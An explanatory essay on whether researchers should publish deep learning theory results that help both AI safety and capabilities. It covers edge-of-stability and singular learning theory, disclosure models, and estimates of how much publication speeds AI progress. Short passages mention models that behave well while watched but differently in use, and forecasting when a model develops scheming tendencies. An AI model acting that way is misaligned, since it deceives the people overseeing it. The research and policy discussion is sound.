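# Whether to publish deep learning theory that helps both AI safety and AI capabilities

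## What these results are and why they have two uses

Deep learning theory is the mathematical and quantitative study of how neural networks learn and perform. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that changes them slightly, over and over, until the network does well on a body of examples. Theorists try to explain and predict what happens during training.

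Some findings in deep learning theory could help people make AI systems safer and also help companies improve capabilities. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, along with the methods that make them do more or do it more cheaply. A finding that plausibly helps both safety and capabilities is a mixed-value result, and whoever has one must decide whether to publish it.

### How training works and what theorists try to predict

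Training needs a score to improve. That score is the loss, the error a model makes when predicting text it has not seen; lower is better. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is one setting of the weights. The gradient at a point gives the direction of steepest climb, and gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

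The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, engineers compute each gradient on a small random batch of data (stochastic gradient descent), and they mostly use refinements such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight.

Training dynamics are the changes in a network's weights, loss and internal structure during training, together with the laws that describe them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this process is hidden. The network's design, the data, the objective and the update rule are all written down, and anyone running the training can record every weight at every step. Training is still hard to predict because so many parts interact, but the paper argues that a theory is emerging from five bodies of work.

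One approach is to study networks simple enough to solve exactly. A deep linear network keeps the layers of a real network but drops the nonlinear operations between them. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that it learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Other theorists let a network's width go to infinity, which simplifies the mathematics. Depending on how they scale the starting weights, they get either a "lazy" network, whose internal representations barely change during training, or a "rich" one, which forms new features as it trains.

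A third group consists of empirical laws, which researchers measured before anyone could derive them. The best known are scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A fourth group concerns hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training starts. One rule is that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. Another result, the maximal update parameterization, lets engineers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. The last group describes behaviour that appears across many different models. For instance, as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models.

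Simon and colleagues set concrete goals for this programme that serve both capabilities and safety, including less hyperparameter tuning, predictive tools for designing datasets, and rigorous foundations for AI safety work. They hope practitioners will get better performance from the same amount of computing power. They also argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe, and that theory could support interpretability, the effort to identify the mechanisms inside a trained network.

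### The largest learning rate that works

A simple example is the limit on how large a step gradient descent can take. Suppose the loss depends on one weight and has the shape of a bowl, ½λx², where x is the weight's distance from the bottom (the error) and λ is the curvature, or how steeply the sides rise. The slope at x is λx, so a step with learning rate η changes the error from x to x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x. Every step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ.

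The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, and so only if λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20:

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Error over three steps, starting at 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Settles smoothly |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Overshoots, but settles |
| 20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | Bounces for ever |
| 25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | Diverges |

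In the last case, the error after ten steps is about 58 times its starting value, and the loss, which grows with the square of the error, is more than 3,000 times larger.

A real network has one such curvature for each of a vast number of directions. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8 in the steep direction and 0.91 in the shallow one, so both errors shrink. At 0.11, the steep direction's factor is −1.2 and the run diverges, although the shallow direction would have converged. The steepest direction, whose curvature researchers call the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate for all the others, including those where progress is slow and a larger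 step would help.

Cohen and colleagues found that training takes real networks up to the limit, although the textbook advice is to stay safely under it. When they trained image classifiers with plain gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, a regime they call the edge of stability. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth by increasing amounts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, then continued to fall unevenly. In another run, they cut the learning rate, which raised the limit, and the sharpness started to climb again towards the new value.

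The run does not diverge, as the table suggests it should, because the loss of a real network is only approximately a bowl. Later theory, which Simon and colleagues summarise, attributes the stability to the terms that the bowl approximation leaves out. In that theory, wide swings push the weights towards flatter regions of the loss, which lowers the sharpness and makes the swings smaller. Training can avoid the edge, but it takes longer. One network needed 3,700 steps at a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge and 1,000 at a larger one.

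The 2021 experiments used full batches, which companies do not use, and the paper noted that under stochastic gradient descent the sharpness does not level off at any fixed value. For some years it was therefore unclear whether the finding applied to language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026), written at Meta, introduced a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute to measure, and reported the same steady rise in models of up to 7 billion weights. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written partly at ByteDance, broadened the definition of the edge of stability to cover random batches and adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It reported that the edge of stability is common but not universal in language models of up to 787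 million weights. The edge of stability disappears when the learning rate gets small enough, as it does late in many runs, or when batches fall below a critical size.

Engineers can already use these results. Language-model training usually begins with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) explains that warmup is needed because the landscape is sharp at first and flattens later, so large early steps make training diverge. *Taming Curvature* (2026) describes a way to limit curvature early in training that avoids loss spikes and widens the range of learning rates that work. Kalra and colleagues used their measure to choose data mixes for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower data. Scores on a mathematics test improved when the model moved away from its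 original solution, while scores on a general test held up better when it stayed close.

The safety uses are further off. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes monitoring curvature during fine-tuning to see whether a model goes through sharp transitions. Another of its questions is what critical learning rate would guarantee that training by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, converges to a state where honesty is the best strategy. The institute knew of no earlier work on either question. A link to interpretability is also conceivable, but Simon and colleagues list how curvature affects the features a network learns as an open problem. On this evidence, the edge of stability is a mixed-value result, and its capability uses are much further along than its safety uses.

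### Singular learning theory and the stages of training

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, has attracted people with the opposite priorities. They start from the fact that a large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, which give different outputs on other inputs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, concludes that a network that behaved well while people watched it may behave differently in use, depending on which solution training found. The theory characterises each solution by how much the weights can vary while the network still fits the data about as well.

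Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The settings with a loss below a small threshold form a disc, and cutting the threshold a hundredfold cuts the disc's area a hundredfold. If the loss is instead (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change it. The settings below the threshold then form a long strip, and cutting the threshold a hundredfold makes the strip only ten times narrower. In both cases, the area scales as the threshold raised to a power called the learning coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip.

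Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned it into a complexity measure for one particular trained network. To estimate it, researchers jostle the weights at random around their trained values and record how much the loss rises on average. In plain words, the coefficient measures how tightly the data hold the weights in place, and so how complicated a solution the network has found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that it can separate models whose training losses look alike. (Papers often write it as λ as well, but it is a different quantity from the curvature above: sharpness is the steepness of the single steepest direction, whereas the coefficient roughly counts how many directions are steep at all.)

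Watanabe's central formula says which solution an ideal Bayesian learner prefers after n examples. Leaving out smaller terms, it is the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + coefficient × log n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude solution has loss 0.50 and coefficient 10, and a refined one has loss 0.49 and coefficient 30. The learner favours the crude solution until about 20,000 examples, then switches quite abruptly to the refined one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *You Are What You Eat* that if the crude solution is a simplified and harmful version of what the developers wanted, training may favour it for a time even though the intended solution fits the data better. However, the formula holds for Bayesian learning, and Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts what gradient descent finds.

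Some evidence suggests that the coefficient is a useful guide. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked it through the training of a language model with about 3 million weights and used its plateaus to divide the run into five stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common short phrases. Over the next two stages, to step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The paper reports no notable change in the fifth stage. It presents the work as a case study and does not prove that the geometry causes the changes.

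A test on a larger model gave more mixed results. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights. They first used direct interventions to find which parts of the model match closing brackets to opening ones, then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its causal importance with a median correlation of 0.51, but much of that correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. The measure closest to the learning coefficient tracked causal change across components in general but missed the growth of bracket-matching parts that had already formed. They also found that the usual method of perturbing the weights moves them by several times their own size at this scale,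 which casts some doubt on earlier estimates for large models.

Safety researchers hope for early warning of changes in a model. Interpretability researchers work out their explanations by hand, one task at a time, whereas a computer can measure geometry at every checkpoint without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. AISI wants to forecast when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply) so that developers can step in early. A reliable coefficient would help interpretability researchers see when and where to look, though they would still have to work out what had changed.

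The same knowledge could also be used to improve capabilities. *Patterning* (2026) combines the coefficient with related measures to connect training data to the structures that form inside a model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most current alignment methods work by shaping the training data. Many methods for making models more capable do too. A developer who knew which data produce which mechanism, and when in the run, could try to make a model more honest or to make its progress in mathematics cheaper. The use for cheaper training is still an inference, because Hoogland and colleagues and Ji and colleagues observed training runs and did not try to make them cheaper.

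### Ideas, artefacts and ways of releasing them

An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. Here it mainly means information that speeds up the building of powerful AI. A capability externality is a gain in capabilities that is a side effect of work meant to improve safety. For example, a safety researcher might publish a curvature monitor that companies then use to train at higher learning rates. How much this gain matters depends on the counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner something happens because the result was published. The acceleration is close to zero if the frontier labs, the companies training the most capable models of their time, already had the monitor.

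The researcher has broadly three options. Open publication releases the full result to everyone as soon as it is ready. Staged release puts it out in parts or after a delay, with a decision at each step. Private circulation shares it only with chosen people who agree not to pass it on.

A theorem or a law is harder to control than the software people often have in mind when they discuss these options. Model weights are a large file that a company can keep on its own servers. The company can charge for each query, log who asks for what, and cut off users who misbehave, until copies of the file circulate. Code gives its owner less control, though the owner can at least withhold it. The limit 2/η takes up less than a line, and nobody can charge for it by the query or take it back from someone who has understood it.

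Kalra and colleagues released the code for Meta's curvature measure, but a competent engineer could rebuild the method without it from a short description: double or halve the learning rate until the next step would make the loss go up instead of down, then narrow the interval by bisection. This takes five or six passes through the model in total. Some laws are expensive to produce because fitting their constants may take many training runs, but the fitted constants are only a few numbers that can be sent in an email.

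Researchers can control a theoretical result only before others understand it, by choosing whom to tell and when. If they share it privately, they have to rely on the recipients' promises not to spread it, because no server restricts access to it. They can publish a withheld result later but can't withdraw a published one, so the order in which they try these options matters.

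## Simple models of the decision to publish

Several researchers have built simple models of when publishing a risky finding does more harm than good. These models concern deliberate misuse or a race to superintelligence, so they need some adapting before they apply to a theorem about training.

### Who gains from disclosure

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and the public later. Critics of the delay also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020)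 asked whether such arguments hold for AI research.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication gives to people who would cause harm with what it gives to people who would prevent it. Would-be attackers gain little if they would have found the result themselves or heard it from each other, or if they can't understand or apply it. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which groups fall in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A deep insight can help even very capable groups, code mostly helps groups that couldn't have written it, and trained weights help groups that couldn't afford the training.

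Defenders also benefit only from information that is new to them and that they can use. Even then, an effective defence has to be possible, someone has to build it, and it has to be cheap enough to be widely adopted.

Software flaws meet these conditions unusually well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Defence is much harder in other fields. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help its neighbours defend themselves against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be hard to defend against because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's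 voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, although they leave out the economic and scientific benefits of openness.

The main worry with training theory is that a developer will build a powerful system before anyone knows how to control it. An appendix to the paper covers such unintended harm by treating careless or hurried developers as the attackers. Frontier labs can certainly apply a new result about training, so how much they gain from its publication depends on whether they would have found it anyway. The defenders are safety researchers, who have no equivalent of a software patch and would take longer to put such results to use. The usual argument for disclosing software flaws is therefore weak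 when applied to training theory.

### Openness in the short run and the long run

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that in the short run, releasing existing work lets more people use it, but that this effect was small at the time because so much was already public. Over a period long enough for new research, openness also affects incentives. A rule that forced every company to share its ideas might discourage investment, since companies would earn less from those ideas. This problem mostly disappears if a single developer chooses to be more open, and Bostrom thinks that choice would plausibly speed up progress, especially in theoretical work. He expected faster progress to be good on balance in the short and medium run, mainly for economic reasons.

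In his long-run analysis, which concerns superintelligent AI, he gives the speed effect little weight because he expects a bit more openness to change the pace only modestly. He worries more about races. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A leader that is two months ahead can't pause that long without letting a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

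In the long run, openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise what AI produces, and it lets outsiders check safety work. Bostrom suggests that developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities, which they can test more objectively. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. The decision to publish mixed-value results is difficult because they often fail that condition.

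He also considers being open early and closed later. If the dangerous stage is far off, whatever a project releases now would have spread by then anyway, so openness adds little risk. In a footnote, he adds that starting closed may be wiser if it is easier to open up later than to close down, as it is with a theorem. The case for early openness weakens as the dangerous stage approaches.

### When several people hold the same result

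Often more than one person is in a position to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes mistaken releases more likely even if everyone means well. Suppose ten people hold a result that is in fact harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. It stays private only if all ten judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that it gets out is

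1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

where p is each person's chance of error and N is the number of people.

| People who can release it | Chance that a harmful result gets out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The highest bidder in an auction is likely to be someone who overestimated the item, and so may have paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from this "winner's curse". Publication is similar, because the most optimistic person who holds a result decides for everyone.

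The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same argument, they would be right or wrong together and the risk would stay at 10%. Real groups are probably somewhere in between. Private circulation therefore still adds risk, because each new recipient might decide that the result is safe to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The holders can pool their evidence, although discussing an infohazard may itself spread the dangerous details. They can each require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, the true values of initiatives and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero, but with two people the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. The holders can also defer to an existing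 institution, a majority vote, or their best guess at how such a vote would go.

One person holding back does less to prevent publication than a shared rule does. If one of the ten has decided to publish a result and then holds back, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish it.

The reverse problem arises when everyone has to agree. If ten people must all consent to publishing a useful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. This applies when all co-authors have to approve a paper, or when a company's review requires several signatures. Mistaken release is the bigger risk when people found the result independently or received it privately, since any of them can publish it alone. A mistaken release is also harder to correct than a mistaken block, since an objector may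 later change their mind.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if people had always followed the principle of conformity, because much progress came from individuals whom their contemporaries opposed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past people deferred to authority so much that some extra unilateralism was useful. They think this deference is weaker in modern science, which rewards originality and being first. That seems especially true of machine learning, where publishing quickly is normal.

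### A worked estimate of the acceleration

None of these models gives the size of the harm. For a result that reduces the compute needed for training, one can roughly estimate it from effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. A lab that doubles its compute efficiency can do what would previously have taken twice the compute.

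The numbers that follow are illustrative. Assume that the effective compute of frontier labs grows tenfold a year. An efficiency gain that multiplies it by g then takes a lab as far as ordinary growth would have taken it in

12 × ln g / ln 10 months

For a 5% gain, g is 1.05 and the acceleration is 0.25 months, or about 8 days. For a threefold gain, it is 5.7 months. These figures assume that the labs lack the result and will use it. If the chance that both are true is only 20%, the expected acceleration falls to 1.5 days for the 5% gain and 1.1 months for the threefold gain.

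Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, partly by comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises capabilities by about one standard deviation of human performance, with wide error bars. On that scale, a threefold increase would add about half a standard deviation, and a 5% increase about a fiftieth of one.

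The tenfold assumption is probably too low. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of 15 to 20 times a year. A much higher figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Faster growth makes any one gain worth less time:

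| Growth in effective compute per year | 5% gain | Threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8 days | 5.7 months |
| 20 times | 6 days | 4.4 months |
| 60 times | 4 days | 3.2 months |

The pace may also have changed recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but expresses doubt that it is. If the change is real, a 5% gain corresponds to fewer days of progress than the table suggests, but each of those days contains more progress.

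### Rediscovery and the safety benefit

The formula treats the head start as permanent, but it lasts only until the labs would have found the result themselves. Suppose they would rediscover a threefold gain after twelve months. If a milestone was ten months away on the old trend, publishing today brings it forward by the full 5.7 months. Publishing doesn't change the date of a milestone that was two years away, because the labs would have rediscovered the gain months before reaching it.

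If the labs would find the same result in three months, publishing it can't bring anything forward by more than three months. With the 20% discount, the expected acceleration is then at most 0.6 months instead of 1.1. This calculation leaves out further discoveries the labs could make with their better models, which could make some of the head start last longer.

Publication may still be worthwhile if it helps safety more than capabilities. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, argue that society should aim for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. The simplest way to apply this is to measure both in time. If a publication brings dangerous AI forward by two days and the necessary safeguard forward by five, the safeguard arrives three days earlier relative to dangerous AI.

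The safety benefit should also be discounted, since safety researchers may already know the result or never use it. If they also have a 20% chance of benefiting, a 5% efficiency gain is worth publishing only if the result saves them more than 8 days when it does help, and a threefold gain only if it saves more than 5.7 months. If their chance is 5%, these thresholds rise to about a month and almost two years. The time saved must be on the safeguard that would otherwise be ready last, because finishing the others sooner doesn't help if that one isn't ready. Many safety results could plausibly save someone a month, but very few could save two years, so a result with a large efficiency gain and a speculative safety use is a poor candidate for open publication.

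### Where the estimate breaks down

A researcher rarely knows how large a gain will be, and a few results may matter far more than the rest. For example, if ninety of a hundred theory results save no compute, nine save 5% each and one gives a threefold gain, the typical result brings no acceleration, but the average is 2.4 days before discounting. The single large gain accounts for about 70% of the total. Gains that large are rare. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that all the public changes to models between 2019 and 2025 together gave 3.7 times the compute efficiency at the small scale they tested.

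Small tests can also miss a large gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times more compute. On the tenfold assumption, a researcher who had only the small run would estimate an acceleration of 15 days when the true figure was more than seven months. Before relying on a small result, it is therefore worth asking whether the theory predicts that the benefit grows with scale.

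Small effects add up when many people publish. A hundred 5% gains at 1.5 days each come to about five months, even though every author could truthfully call their own contribution negligible. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore whether another group will soon publish the same thing and to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The discount for rediscovery inside the labs can still apply, because that rediscovery would happen whatever rule academics followed. The total is limited, however, because about 23 separate gains of 5% would account for a full year of threefold efficiency growth. If the labs adopted many more than that from academia each year, academic work would have to explain more than all the measured progress. In practice, many gains overlap and don't multiply.

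Measuring only how far the frontier moves also leaves out Bostrom's concern about races. Suppose the leading lab already has a threefold gain from the result and is eight months ahead of a rival that lacks it. Publication doesn't speed up the leader, but if the rival adopts the result, the lead shrinks to 2.3 months. The leader can then no longer pause for six months to make its system safe without losing its lead.

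Some benefits can't be measured in months either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. He judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawback of giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. If the disclosure helps companies agree on common limits, it could matter a great deal even if it saves safety researchers no time.

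One could also measure the harm and benefit of publishing as changes in the chance of a catastrophe, again with invented numbers. If losing a month of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance, losing 1.5 days adds about 0.005 points. If the same publication has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a failure that is otherwise 10% likely, it removes 0.01 points, so publishing is the better choice. If its chance of preventing the failure is one in ten thousand, it removes 0.001 points, and not publishing is better.

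## What alignment researchers have argued about publishing theory and interpretability

Whether a result clears the thresholds above depends on how much it would help frontier labs and how much it would help safety researchers. The people who do this research disagree about both. Much of their argument is about interpretability, but most of that applies to deep learning theory too, since both fields try to explain what happens inside a network.

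### Is theory worth the risk?

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to develop singular learning theory for alignment, accepts that the theory could improve capabilities. Murfet pointed out that nobody understood why transformers, the design behind most language models, obey scaling laws. Researchers also didn't know how a falling loss produces abilities such as in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A theory that explained these things might let engineers build the same abilities into smaller models or increase the scaling exponent.

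The exponent sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −α. Halving it then takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With illustrative exponents of 0.05 and 0.06:

| Removable loss falls to | Extra compute at α = 0.05 | Extra compute at α = 0.06 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 million times | 100,000 times | 10-fold |
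| One quarter | 1.1 trillion times | 11 billion times | 100-fold |

A 5% efficiency gain saves the same share of compute at every scale, whereas the share saved by a better exponent grows with scale. A theory that improved the exponent would therefore be one of the rare results that matter far more than the rest. Murfet didn't claim to have such a theory, and warned that singular learning theory was not yet a theory of deep learning and might never become one.

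Murfet compares deep learning theory to thermodynamics. Engineers built steam engines without thermodynamics, but it helped them make further progress once the engines were too big and complex for tinkering. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory, drew a different lesson from the same history in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He said people needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. Both readings are reasonable, and they suggest that a good theory of training would be hard to restrict to either safety or capabilities.

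The case for taking the risk is that it is hard to align something you don't understand. If the features of intelligence that matter for alignment appear in every sufficiently capable learning system, theorists can study them with some confidence that their findings will hold in larger models. If those features vary between systems, Murfet thinks developers will have to get lucky and stay lucky. Murfet also thinks we seem to know enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but not enough to align it, and so "we have to take some risks".

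This argument depends on engineering being able to reach AGI without much new theory. If engineering would stall first, theory might be what gets it moving again, and Murfet agrees that theory research would then probably do more harm than good. Even a small chance of a stall matters a lot. Suppose publishing an advance brings AGI forward by one month if engineering is enough, but by five years if it isn't. With a 5% chance of a stall, the expected acceleration is

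0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60 ≈ 4 months

and three of those four months come from the unlikely case. The recent faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss makes a stall look less likely, but the loss figures can't tell us how much of the improvement came from theory developed inside the company.

Murfet's argument also supports doing the research more strongly than it supports publishing it. If alignment needs a theory, alignment researchers need access to it, but other people may not. Timaeus, where Murfet became head of research, has treated research and publication as separate decisions. Its launch post, *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), acknowledged that fundamental progress could speed up capabilities in the medium term. When a reader asked about publication, the team replied that its policy was "not publish-by-default" and that it decided project by project. The team judged that its priorities at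 the time posed no significant risk.

### When to stop sharing

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought interpretability researchers should expect to make their work private at some point. Soares supported the field and wanted it to grow, which secrecy would make harder, and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But Soares thought that if the field ever understood networks well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements before it solved alignment, and would need to go private before finding them.

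Soares preferred a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and commit not to use what they learned to push the capabilities frontier. Soares admitted that this would slow research, and thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities work private.

It is hard to know when to stop publishing openly. A field can publish harmlessly for years because its tools are too weak to help anyone, but that is little evidence of what will happen when the tools improve. There was already a hint in 2023 that interpretability could advance capabilities, since work on induction circuits had helped inspire new model designs such as Hungry Hungry Hippos.

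In the replies to Soares, a writer known as 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. If interpretability is instead a set of software tools, it needs thousands of users who complain, fix bugs and add features, as happened with the open-source libraries for training networks. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

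This objection is weaker for pure theory. Outside use doesn't improve the limit 2/η. But the learning coefficient is only useful if researchers can estimate it, and outside testing does improve the estimation methods. For example, Ji and colleagues could find a flaw in the usual method because it was public. A closed network would need enough people and compute to find such mistakes itself.

Another person replied that voluntary restraint creates a selection effect, because if only people who worry about alignment hold back, those who think capable systems will align themselves will build the fastest-advancing ones. This is a real drawback, but it applies more to people who give up capabilities work than to a theorist who delays a paper.

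Others who replied supported Soares. One pointed out that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so capabilities researchers may start looking to interpretability for ideas, much as Murfet's engineers turned to thermodynamics. Another said that being able to steer a powerful AI is itself a powerful capability, so successful alignment research is almost inevitably capabilities research. A third suggested working only under non-disclosure agreements once a project seems to be making progress, even though this would be less efficient.

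### Do small harms count?

Some alignment researchers want to keep nearly all ideas about AI private. They judge a result by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, because they think what matters is which is solved first. Far more people work on capabilities, and alignment researchers may already have more of the insights they need, so a public result could easily help capabilities more. These researchers count even small harms, and they argue that discussing an idea that is already public can still do harm by drawing attention to it and spreading it further.

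The first part of this seems right, and it matches the previous section's comparison between days of acceleration and days saved on a safeguard. But it doesn't follow that almost everything fails the test. Opponents of strict secrecy argue that if there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and the two groups are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by only about 10%. The accidental help from safety papers should be smaller still, while secrecy might halve the pace of safety research.

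Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and the safeguard against it is four years away. Ending all publication would delay dangerous AI by at most half a year, but it would delay the safeguard by four years. The safeguard would then arrive at least two and a half years after dangerous AI, instead of one year before it.

These numbers support publication. However, research that safety groups already share privately would not slow down by half without publication, and an average is a poor guide to the rare large result. Critics of openness often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it turned erratic text predictors into useful products. Others doubt that it would have arrived much later without them. Still, the calculation makes it hard to defend withholding everything, so any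 argument for withholding has to be about particular results.

A further objection is that machine learning researchers have plenty of ideas but don't know which ones work. They see far more proposals than they can test, and many clever ones have come to nothing, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks. If so, a lab gains very little from a theorist's conjecture and much more from a law that the theorist has checked on models of several sizes. But safety researchers need the same checks before they can rely on the law, so leaving out the experiments makes a paper less useful to them as well as to the lab.

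Some researchers take a more moderate position. They reject any general rule and compare how easily each result would advance alignment with how easily it would advance capabilities. They would publish further evidence for a known finding without much worry, and they consider methods for detecting what a network represents usually fairly safe to publish. They would first share a basic insight into how networks compute with a few trusted people, because it might suggest a new architecture or training method. A run of harmless papers is not much reassurance about the next one, since most of the effect probably comes from a handful of results.

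Some interpretability researchers doubt that anyone can make this comparison in advance. They expect a result's value for alignment and its value for capabilities to rise together, because both come from understanding the network. Someone who understood a language model well enough to write an equally good one by hand, in ordinary code, would know a lot about how to align it and how to improve it. It might take years to learn which use came first. The edge of stability provides some support for this, since its uses for language models took about five years to appear.

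Others think the debate gives publication too much weight. If a project's results would be harmful to publish, they say, it would usually have been better to choose a different project. They also note that university researchers have to publish to have a career, so persuading them to study interpretability instead of capabilities could be an improvement even if some of their papers also help capabilities. That argument applies to researchers who would otherwise work on capabilities, but it gives a theorist who already works on alignment no reason to publish a particular result.

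### Measuring safety against capabilities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety score, then its effect on general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy. The method should improve the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

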